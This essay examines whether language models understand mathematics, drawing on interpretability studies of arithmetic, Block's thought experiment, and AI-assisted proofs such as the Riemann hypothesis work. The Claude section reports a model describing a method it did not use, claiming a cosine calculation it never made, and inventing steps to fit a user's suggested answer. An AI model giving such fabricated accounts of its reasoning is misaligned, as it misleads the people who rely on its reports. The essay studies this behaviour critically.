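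Another of their experiments suggests that much of the problem is inconsistency from one attempt to the next. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and tested it again. Giving it each of the five tests once exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, and giving it a single test five times did so 20.2% of the time. Without the test that requires a new example, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. If the model could state rules but not use them, we would expect different tests to expose failures much more often than repeating one test does.

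### A network that adds on a circle

Questioning a model can show that two of its answers conflict, but not how it produced them. To find that out, researchers have to examine the calculations inside the network, which is easiest when the network is small. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this with Beckmann and Queloz's main example, a network that learned addition modulo 113.

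They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. Its method of adding angles on a circle works like this:

1. Choose a whole number *k* and let *w* = 2π*k*/113. Convert *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and do the same for *b*.
2. Combine them with the formula cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*), and use the matching formula for the sine.
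3. For every possible answer *c*, calculate cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is 1 for the correct answer and less than 1 for every other.
4. Do this for several values of *k*, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

A single value of *k* isn't enough, because some wrong answers come very close to 1. The network used five values. For 55 + 71, the scores of the correct answer, 13, and of one wrong answer, 21, are:

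| *k* | Score for 13 | Score for 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 (0.998 before rounding) |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 |

(The network gives some values of *k* more weight than others, but the principle is the same.)

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network used the formulas or only resembled them. They removed the five frequencies from its calculations, and it did no better than guessing. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, it did slightly better than before. This is strong evidence that the network used the method.

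The network began to develop the circular method while it still relied on memorised answers, but its accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as training removed those answers. Anyone who judged the network by its answers alone would have thought it was still only memorising after it had begun to learn the method.

This network should satisfy philosophers who care about process, because its method works for every pair of numbers and a mathematician can prove why. But it can't describe that method or perform any other task. It is also a poor guide to other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn quite different mechanisms for the same task.

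### Many rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked inside four language models trained on ordinary text and found a much less tidy way of calculating. The models were Pythia, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3, all of which have inner workings that are open to researchers.

Their main example is 226 − 68, which is 158. To find the parts of the network that matter, they ran the model on this problem but replaced the activity of one part with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the model then became less likely to answer 158, that part had contributed to the answer. In the second half of the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each layer, or 1.5% of them, were enough to do the arithmetic. (A neuron is one of the simple units whose outputs the network passes from layer to layer.)

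Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One activates for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range more likely. Others react to whether the first number is even, or whether a number falls within a certain range. No single rule picks out 158. If one rule favours answers from 150 to 180 and another favours answers ending in 8, both favour 158, 168 and 178, and further rules have to separate those three.

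Nikankin and colleagues could sort 91% of the important neurons into types like these. When they switched off one type, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, so the remaining rules often still produced the right answer. On problems the model got wrong, its rules gave the correct answer less support than on problems it got right, even though it had slightly more rules for them.

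The researchers concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers. Rules about which answers are likely in base 10 would be little use in base 9, so a similar mechanism could explain some of GPT-4's failures there. Pythia's rules built up gradually during training, and the researchers saw no sign of a separate general method at any stage they examined, unlike in the network that added on a circle.

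However, the smaller Llama model processes every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so 226 isn't split into 2, 2 and 6. This makes the school method for subtraction harder to use, because it works on separate digits. A child who had learned a different symbol for every number up to 1,000 would also have trouble borrowing from the tens column. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that processes digits one at a time might calculate differently. They also accept that they chose the types of rule themselves, which may have influenced what they found.

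The rules of thumb are also reasonable. An even number minus an even number is even, and good mental calculators use facts like that to check their answers. But the models seem to lack a way to guarantee the result. A child who borrows correctly in every column will always get the right answer, while hundreds of rules that each make some answers more likely will usually produce it.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

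Lindsey and colleagues found a more organised mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simplified copy of the network from easier-to-interpret parts, called features, and traced how these affected one another while the model added 36 and 59.

The model added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and estimated that the total was near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total had to end in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

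The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. That is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but the tracing had shown a different method. When the researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths.

They suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. It learned to explain addition from what people had written, which describes carrying the 1. But it had to learn to add in a single step without instructions, because nobody writes down how to do that.

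This weakens one of Bubeck's signs of intelligence. A fluent explanation from GPT-4 may have shown that it knew how people explain such an answer, not how it had found the answer. Claude's account was still good mathematics and would earn a pupil full marks.

The tracing also produced a result in the model's favour. The feature that combines a final 6 with a final 9 was also active in texts with no addition sign. In one, the model was filling in the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The model therefore used the same piece of arithmetic in very different settings, which a collection of copied sums could not do.

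*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) also reports that Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number when the researchers could find no sign of any such calculation. If the user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and made up steps that led to it. But when it had to find the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal calculation. This matters for reasoning models, because their written working may be either the calculation that leads to the answer or steps made up to fit an answer the model already had.

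The method misses a lot, so failing to find a calculation does not prove there was none. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the network did. They tested their main conclusions by altering the original network and watching its output, which makes the positive findings more trustworthy than the negative ones.

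### People don't know how they calculate either

Defenders of language models can reply that people also misreport how they calculate. An adult adding 36 and 59 may add 60 to 36 and take 1 away, then say "I carried the 1" because school taught them to explain sums that way. They may also remember that 6 + 9 is 15, and nobody can describe how they retrieve such a fact. Anthropic points out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

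Claude's inaccurate description of how it added 36 and 59 can't show that it doesn't understand addition, since hardly anyone who understands addition can accurately describe their own mental processes. A more reasonable requirement is that the system can use the method it describes. A teacher would test a pupil on this by setting a new sum that needs carrying in two columns and asking to see the working. GPT-4 did fairly well by this standard when Bubeck's team asked it for written steps.

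The reply doesn't justify the invented cosine, because claiming a calculation that was never done gives no reason to believe the answer. By contrast, a person who adds by a shortcut but describes the school method misdescribes their method but still gets the sum right.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block gave a famous argument that how a machine produces its answers matters even if the answers are good. He imagined a machine that can hold a sensible conversation of some fixed length on any subject. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length in advance. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

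Block's machine would pass Bubeck's kind of test. It could explain Euclid's proof, say what happens if we add 2 instead of 1, and admit a mistake when challenged. But Block thought it was obvious that the machine had no intelligence, because its programmers had done all the thinking. If he is right, two systems can give the same replies when only one of them understands, so understanding must involve more than the replies.

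People who define understanding by performance can insist, odd as it sounds, that Block's lookup machine understands. They can also point out that nobody could build it, because even a short conversation has too many possible versions to store. Any real system that copes with open-ended questioning must be doing something other than looking up whole replies. Block's argument therefore refutes the claim that giving good answers is the same as understanding, but good answers are still evidence of understanding.

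The studies of real networks support this. Claude uses a look-up table for the last digits of two numbers, but the table has only 100 entries, and many people have memorised the same one. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and the model calculates them by combining the table with an estimate. This method is very different from Block's machine, but it also falls short of proving that the answer must be 95.

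A sound process might still not be enough. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) discuss the writer Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of falling dominoes. To test whether 641 is prime, someone sets up a row of 641 dominoes and knocks over the first. The falling dominoes test possible divisors, then knock over one row to signal a divisor or a different row to signal a prime.

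For 641, the row of dominoes that would signal a divisor stays standing. An observer who tracked every domino could correctly say that the row stayed up because no neighbouring domino hit it, but this explanation misses the more important reason, that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi use the example against researchers who treat an accurate internal record of objects and their changes as a sign of human-like understanding. They do not claim that AI models cannot understand.

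Critics could answer that a model might also represent the fact that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if any abstract idea can count as part of the record, the theory explains much less and becomes hard to test. The dominoes are also a problem for anyone who judges understanding by process, because they carry out a correct method for finding primes and nobody thinks they understand what a prime is. Critics who reject rules of thumb as the wrong kind of process therefore still have to say what would make a process the right kind.

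### Why GPT-4's own method is unknown

Nobody outside OpenAI could study GPT-4's internals this way, because the company never released the network. Even Bubeck, who had special access to the model, wanted to study simpler systems. He compared GPT-4 to a waterfall, saying that nobody could work out why water freezes by staring at one and that researchers needed small, controlled experiments with pure water. But small networks use different methods from one another, and GPT-4's may have been different again. One small network adds numbers by representing them as points on a circle, while others use hundreds of rules of thumb.

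GPT-4's mistakes are the only remaining clue to how it calculated. When adding 36 and 59, someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, which is ten too low. A system that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit can also answer 105, which is ten too high. GPT-4's wrong answers to 285 × 796, which began and ended correctly but went wrong in the middle, look more like the errors of such a system than those of someone following the school method. Two wrong answers are weak evidence, though, and outsiders can't collect more because OpenAI has withdrawn the model.

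## Whether proving new theorems shows understanding

In his March 2023 interview with Microsoft Research, Sébastien Bubeck said that GPT-4 could not prove theorems that people did not already know how to prove. He thought a later system plausibly would, and that this would leave "no ambiguity". He was discussing how to test intelligence, but proving new theorems also appeals as a test of mathematical understanding, because a model can't have copied the proof of a theorem that nobody has proved.

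The test should be limited to theorems that mathematicians have tried and failed to prove. Otherwise a pocket calculator could pass it by establishing that 48,317 × 60,291 = 2,913,080,247, which probably nobody had ever written down. GPT-4's inability to prove new theorems is not a sign that it understood nothing, since most people who understand calculus have never proved one either.

### A debate about new techniques

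In December 2024 Bubeck, who had moved to OpenAI, debated Tom McCoy of Yale University, the lead author of "Embers of Autoregression". According to the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024), Bubeck spoke for, and McCoy against, the motion that the current way of scaling up language models was enough to generate the "new proof techniques needed to resolve major open mathematical conjectures". The example conjecture was P ≠ NP, meaning that computers can quickly check the answers to some problems that they can't quickly solve.

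This asks for more than Bubeck's test of 2023, because people often prove new theorems with old techniques.

McCoy's research gave a reason to doubt that a model could invent a new technique. GPT-4 had done worse on tasks that are rare on the internet, and a new technique wouldn't be there at all. But the tasks included sorting words and decoding ciphers, so someone could accept all his findings and still expect a better model to invent a technique.

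The case for understanding is easier to make from the trend. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* summarises a podcast in which Bubeck said that in two years models had gone from simulating minutes of a student's thinking to days, or even a week. That is impressive, but a model could work for a week without having a new idea. Bubeck also recalled a conference where 80% of the mathematicians in the room thought scaled-up language models could not solve open research problems.

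### Ten solutions that already existed

The first widely publicised claim that a model had crossed Bubeck's line was wrong. It concerned problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others (Ha, 2025, *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math*). Bloom objected, and Weil deleted the post. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

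Many people read a tweet by Bubeck the same way. The Decoder reports that he later explained that the models had found the solutions mostly by searching the literature. The website listed the problems as open, but mathematicians had already published answers.

Finding them still took some skill. A paper may solve a problem without mentioning it, in the vocabulary of a different field, so a search for the problem's wording would miss the paper. If a model recognises that two differently worded statements are equivalent, it has something like what Beckmann and Queloz call conceptual understanding, though Weil had claimed a different ability for it.

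The episode also showed a weakness in Bubeck's test. The person who kept the list did not know that these problems had been solved, so a proof can look new to experts even if the model got it from an existing source. This is less likely with a very famous problem, because news of a solution would spread.

### GPT-5 as a collaborator

A month later, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) presented four new results in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. These concerned Erdős problems, the limits of algorithms that must make decisions before they have seen all their input, the counting of patterns in branching networks, and an open problem about networks that change over time. The human authors checked the proofs carefully and called the results "modest in scope but profound in implication". They wrote that GPT-5 could produce complete new proofs when an expert guided it. They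 also warned that it could make mistakes confidently and defend them ardently, as Bubeck had said of GPT-4.

The paper's first experiment shows in more detail what GPT-5 could do with little help. It concerns gradient descent, which looks for the lowest point of a function. We start somewhere, measure the slope, move downhill by the slope times a fixed step size *η*, and repeat. If the heights along the way are 10, 6, 4 and 3, the drops are 4, 2 and 1, each smaller than the last. A recent paper examined which step sizes guarantee that the drops never grow, for valley-shaped functions whose slope changes at a rate of at most *L*. Its first version proved this for step sizes up to 1/*L* and showed that it can fail above 1.75/*L*. A second version proved it for the remaining step sizes, from 1/*L* to 1.75/*L*.

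Bubeck gave GPT-5 only the first version and asked it to improve the result. After about 17 minutes it produced a correct proof for step sizes up to 1.5/*L*. For a function of one variable, the proof uses the slopes *g* and *g*′ at two successive points, their difference *Δ* = *g*′ − *g*, the function's drop *D* from the first point to the second, and its next drop *D*′.

1. Because the slope can't change too fast, *D* ≥ *ηgg*′ + *Δ*²/(2*L*).
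2. Because the function is valley-shaped, *D*′ ≤ *ηg*′².
3. Subtracting the second from the first gives *D* − *D*′ ≥ −*ηg*′*Δ* + *Δ*²/(2*L*).
4. Since *g*′ = *g* + *Δ*, the term −*ηg*′*Δ* equals −*ηgΔ* − *ηΔ*². Another standard fact about such functions is that −*ηgΔ* ≥ *Δ*²/*L*.
5. Therefore *D* − *D*′ ≥ (1.5/*L* − *η*)*Δ*².

If *η* is at most 1.5/*L*, the right side can't be negative, so the second drop is no bigger than the first.

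The proof uses textbook facts, and Bubeck describes it as a more standard variant of the proof in the first version. GPT-5 did not find the clever weighting of inequalities that the human authors had used to reach 1.75/*L*. Bubeck estimated that some experts could have matched GPT-5's result in hours and that most would have needed a few days. People had already proved a stronger result, so GPT-5's doesn't count as a new theorem. But the question was too recent to be in the training data, and Bubeck checked the model's working to make sure it had not searched the web. An unreleased OpenAI model later reached 1.75/*L* when given only the question.

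In other cases the person contributed more. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 for the symmetries of an equation about waves near a rotating black hole, and it wrongly answered that there were none worth mentioning. He then asked about the same equation in flat space, which is an easier problem, and GPT-5 solved it. When he asked about the black hole again, it answered correctly. Lupsasca thought of posing the easier problem, much as William Hart had thought of removing the square roots one at a time when he questioned GPT-4.

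Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor who now works at OpenAI, had spent more than 40 hours on a 42-year-old problem about an optimisation method without making progress. He then solved it with ChatGPT in twelve hours over three evenings, according to The Decoder. The theorem was new, but Ryu caught the errors and chose which ideas to pursue, and that judgment is a large part of what we would want a test of understanding to measure.

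### From one counterexample to 372 problems

In 2026 the results became much bigger, often with less human help. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the change to May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs, out of a given number of points in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Timothy Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), observed that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he thought that no human should get credit for the solution.

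In September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, and the proof shows that it can. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that about ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It is 166 pages long, and 616,000 lines of Lean code certify it.

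Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing such flows by hand for simpler equations. In August, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took the same approach much further, with some help from AI. Gamburd writes that OpenAI's system built its strategy from this human work. The agents therefore had a direction to work in, but they still had to find a proof that nobody had found.

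*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem stands, because Lean checked it. But readers can't learn from the 166-page written proof how the checked argument works, just as Claude's account of carrying the 1 did not describe how it had added 36 and 59.

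OpenAI then gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. On 6 October it published 722 papers on 372 of them, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

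Most of these results came from a single prompt, so nobody could have steered the model as Ryu did. The results took about three hours of computing each, on average. For a typical result, people did little beyond posing the problem and writing the mathematics that the model learned from.

The most striking result did not come from this standard procedure. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which for numbers *s* above 1 is the sum

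1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + 1/4*ˢ* + ⋯

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Its zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how regularly the primes are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has real part ½. Until October, mathematicians knew only that these real parts lie between 0 and 1, and could rule out only a thin region near each edge. OpenAI's paper proved that none is above 7/8.

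This limits how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from the standard estimate. The error is now at most about *x*^(7/8), and the full hypothesis would lower this bound to about *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10¹⁶, the two bounds are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Specialists certified the proof as correct the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted every step.

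Bubeck had imagined almost exactly this in 2023, except that his model worked alone, while Alpöge guided Claude for months. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that current AI could not have managed it without an exceptionally talented mathematician. Quanta Magazine also judges that this proof, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required Alpöge's expertise. Alpöge himself wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

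The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the greater achievement, but the October release is better evidence of what a model can do by itself.

The Riemann result is also stronger because people had named the problem in advance. OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it tried, and a critic could suspect that those were the ones that happened to suit a machine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that this was a reasonable question about the earlier results. Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. The forecasters that Williams cites had put the chance at 10% that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a list of famous problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

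### Whether discovery is only search

Some mathematicians accept the results but think that a machine can reach them by searching on a huge scale. In August 2026 Gowers observed that most of the successes so far had been counterexamples. He attributed them to "wide knowledge and the ability to explore many paths" that people would judge unpromising, in a passage that Gamburd quotes. Counterexamples suit this approach because a single one is enough, however many attempts fail. Two months later, though, only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples. Most of the others proved or disproved general statements.

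A proof checker makes search far more powerful. Suppose a proof has 61 steps and a system gets each one right once in 100 tries. Its chance of getting the whole proof right in one attempt is 1 in 10¹²². If a checker verifies each step as the system tries it, the system needs about 6,100 tries on average. A poor prover with a good checker can therefore succeed, and the finished proof will look the same as one by a system that understood the mathematics.

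But this calculation assumes that somebody has already listed the 61 steps. A checker can reject false steps, but it can't identify which true ones help prove the theorem. In Euclid's proof about primes, Lean would also accept adding 2 instead of 1, though that wouldn't help. Infinitely many true statements could come next, so a system that finds long proofs must have some way of telling the promising ones from the rest. Critics may call that a learned habit, but in a mathematician we would call it a feel for the subject and count it as part of understanding.

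### Whether discovery is only recombination

A related objection, which has some merit, is that the models only combine what people had already worked out. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument for the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

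However, "recombination" can mean combining features that make a text look like a proof, or combining methods in a valid proof. GPT-4 did only the first in its failed proof of Fermat's little theorem. The second requires making sure that each method applies and that the result of the first is what the next step requires. Mathematicians count this as discovery when people do it. In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, the Fields Medalist Terence Tao said that solving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or "a new connection between two previously unconnected areas".

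So the objection works against the claim that the models invented wholly new techniques, which was the subject of the 2024 motion, but it is a much weaker argument that they did not understand the old ones. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't accept the objection even against the claim about new techniques, because he thinks OpenAI's 372 sets of results contain clever new ideas that mathematicians have yet to absorb.

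Gamburd describes two harder tests, one proposed by Gowers and the other by Peter Sarnak, a number theorist at Princeton. Gowers wants theorems whose methods are "new and surprising" but come to seem natural with hindsight. Sarnak would give a system no outside data or theory, state a conjecture that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan made in 1916, and ask whether it is true. He expects the system to fail, because the known proof depends on theories that mathematicians built over decades.

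Gowers's test seems fair, although people would have to study the proofs first. Sarnak's test would show whether a machine can build mathematics from nothing, but it is too strict as a test of understanding because no single person could pass it. Pierre Deligne, who proved Ramanujan's conjecture in the 1970s, relied on other people's theories, and nobody doubts that he understood them.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has lost patience with new tests. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics say that AI will impress them when it does some particular thing, then name another thing once it has. His post on the Riemann proof mocks them in its title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Many readers missed the irony and scolded him for insulting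 the models.)

His complaint is fair against anyone who once said that proving a major new theorem would settle the matter, but not every critic said that. Emily Bender's argument about form and meaning never depended on whether a model could prove new theorems. Sarnak first described his test in January 2025, before any of these results.

### Marcus's reply

The day after OpenAI's October release, Gary Marcus responded in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), much as he had responded to "Sparks of AGI". He complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor the model's architecture, training or failure rate. Outsiders could not tell whether Lean only checked the model's finished proofs or also gave it feedback as it wrote them. Marcus concluded that the system might be a real step towards AGI or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data", which would be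 of no use in fields where a computer can't check the answers.

Part of this was out of date within days, when Leech and colleagues reported that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, which gives a rough failure rate. But OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

OpenAI's secrecy matters less here than it did in 2023, because nobody needs the training data to know that the Riemann hypothesis was an open problem. But OpenAI has not disclosed how its model got its results, which gives anyone who judges understanding by the process good reason to withhold judgment. The proofs are public, so those who judge it by performance can do so now.

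Marcus's doubt about generality is a good objection to calling the system AGI, but a weaker objection to the claim that it understands mathematics. Williams imagines models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding, and some people who understood mathematics have had similar limitations. A failure within mathematics would be stronger evidence against understanding, such as a model that proves research theorems but also writes a confident "proof" of a false one, as several leading models did in *Beyond Benchmarks*.

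### How AI proofs use earlier results

If the models mainly repeated human proofs, we would expect them to rely on the same earlier results as people. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (November 2026), using Euclid's *Elements*, whose 465 propositions are each proved from definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. They gave three models the statement of each proposition and a list of what they could cite, but not Euclid's proofs. They then compared the models' citations with those in the standard English translation.

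The overlap between two proofs is the number of citations they share divided by the number of different citations in both together. If one proof cites propositions 1, 2 and 4 and another cites 2, 4, 5 and 6, they share two out of five, an overlap of 0.4. Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average overlap of about 0.68 with one another, but only 0.37 with the human proofs. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of the human ones. The models tended to build an argument from the basics where Euclid used a later, more powerful result.

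Li and colleagues also sorted the proofs by how they differed from Euclid's:

| Model | Same citations | Same route, more or less detail | Different route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (three runs) | 5% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6% | 87% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 63% | 35% |

(For Opus, these are the figures after it had redone the roughly 2% of its proofs that contained errors. The two newer models made none.)

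Euclid's *Elements* must be among the most often repeated mathematical texts in any model's training data, yet the models did not reproduce its citations. GPT-6 Astra proved about a third of the propositions differently from Euclid, which is hard to explain as copying from him, though it could have learned other proofs from later textbooks.

The difference in style is smaller than the overlap scores suggest. Most of the AI proofs followed Euclid's route and differed from his in how much they spelled out. The researchers had asked the models to list everything they used, while Euclid often left an axiom unstated. Some resemblance between three runs of one model is also to be expected. All these theorems are more than two thousand years old, so the study can show how models prove things but not whether they can discover anything.

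### What the new theorems show about GPT-4

The systems of 2026 are so different from GPT-4 that their success is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 understood mathematics. GPT-4 had learned mainly by predicting text. Its successors also learn from rewards, and Gamburd points out that in mathematics a proof checker can assign these without a human judge. The later systems also do far more calculation. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about as much work as one agent would in a hundred years, whereas GPT-4 had to start answering Bubeck's team immediately.

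The available evidence suggests that GPT-4 lacked more than time and tools. Even with repeated feedback, it found Lean proofs for hardly any of Yousefzadeh and Cao's small statements from the 2022 olympiad problem. It could rarely correct the errors that a checker found. More attempts would have helped a little, but later training probably gave its successors something that GPT-4 did not have.

The new theorems refute some general claims. The mathematicians at Bubeck's conference who thought language models could not solve open problems were wrong, unless they would not count these systems as scaled-up language models. Anyone who said that a language model can only repeat proofs people have already written was also wrong. Bender and Koller's argument is harder to refute this way because it concerns models that learn only from the form of language, and a model that learns from a checker's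 verdicts has another source of information.

Bubeck deserves some credit for saying in 2023 that a later system might well cross his line, when many mathematicians disagreed. But his forecast is not evidence for his view of GPT-4. Someone who thought GPT-4 understood no mathematics could have made the same prediction by expecting companies to find better ways to train its successors.

Whether GPT-4 understood mathematics therefore still depends on what GPT-4 itself did. It could explain why Chebyshev's inequality does not cover √2 − 2 but could not prove a new theorem, which is also true of nearly every student who understands the inequality.

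## Whether a correct proof without insight counts as understanding

In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck imagined a model proving the Riemann hypothesis in Lean with concepts no human could understand, and asked whether the hypothesis would really be proven. "I guess it is proven," he told Microsoft Research, but he wasn't sure this was what people had wanted. He described mathematics as "a language between humans" and thought questions like this might become the real test of intelligence.

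Levent Alpöge's proof came close to being a correct proof without insight in November 2026. He and Claude produced about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result within a day. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

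Buzzard was talking about people, and whether Claude understands the proof is a separate question. For example, a mathematician who died and left a notebook that nobody can read may have understood a proof that no living person does. A student may also come to understand a proof that a computer found by blind search.

### What people gained when the proof passed

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results now hold without the "if", and nobody has to understand Alpöge's proof to use them.

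The proof is hard to read. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that it came in 175,188 files, only one of which contained any comments, and took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. The final argument made up only 6.6% of the code. The rest built tools for it, including well-established theories that Lean's library did not yet contain. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later admitted this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000.

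*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) separates mathematical knowledge from understanding. It defines knowledge as results together with the arguments and evidence for them, and understanding as a grasp of how the ideas depend on one another that is clear enough for people to question them. On the day of certification, mathematicians could say publicly why they accepted the theorem, but not yet why the argument worked.

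### A proof that is easy to check and hard to see through

The same gap can appear in a proof that fits in one sentence. Some primes are sums of two squares, such as 13 = 3² + 2² and 29 = 5² + 2². In fact, every prime *p* that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof of this in 1990. Gupta and Pruthi use it as an example because many mathematicians can easily verify it but struggle to understand it. Written out, it goes like this:

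1. List all triples of positive whole numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*) with *x*² + 4*yz* = *p*. For 13, these are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1).
2. Replace each triple by another, using the rule in the table below.
3. The new triple is also on the list, and using the rule again brings back the old one. Only (1, 1, (*p* − 1)/4) stays the same. The triples therefore form pairs with one left over, so the list has an odd number of them.
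4. Now swap *y* and *z* instead. This also pairs up triples, but their number is odd, so at least one must stay the same. In that triple *y* = *z*, which makes *p* equal to *x*² + (2*y*)².

| If | Replace (*x*, *y*, *z*) by |
|---|---|
| *x* < *y* − *z* | (*x* + 2*z*, *z*, *y* − *x* − *z*) |
| *y* − *z* < *x* < 2*y* | (2*y* − *x*, *y*, *x* − *y* + *z*) |
| *x* > 2*y* | (*x* − 2*y*, *x* − *y* + *z*, *y*) |

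(If *x* were equal to *y* − *z* or 2*y*, *p* would not be prime.)

For 13, the rule exchanges (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1) and leaves (1, 1, 3) unchanged. Swapping *y* and *z* leaves (3, 1, 1) unchanged, which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

Anyone who knows school algebra can check the rule. In the first row, for example, (*x* + 2*z*)² + 4*z*(*y* − *x* − *z*) multiplies out to *x*² + 4*yz*. But a reader can't tell from the proof where the rule came from or why it should leave exactly one triple unchanged.

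Alexander Spivak later found a picture that explains both. It is a windmill on squared paper, with a square of side *x* in the middle and a rectangle attached to each side. Each rectangle starts at a corner, runs a distance *y* along the side and sticks out by *z*, and all four turn the same way. The total area is *x*² + 4*yz*. The triple (3, 1, 1) is a three-by-three square with one small square on each side. The triple (1, 3, 1) is one small square with a strip of three laid along each side. The two windmills have the same outline. Zagier's rule keeps the outline of a windmill and changes which square counts as the middle.

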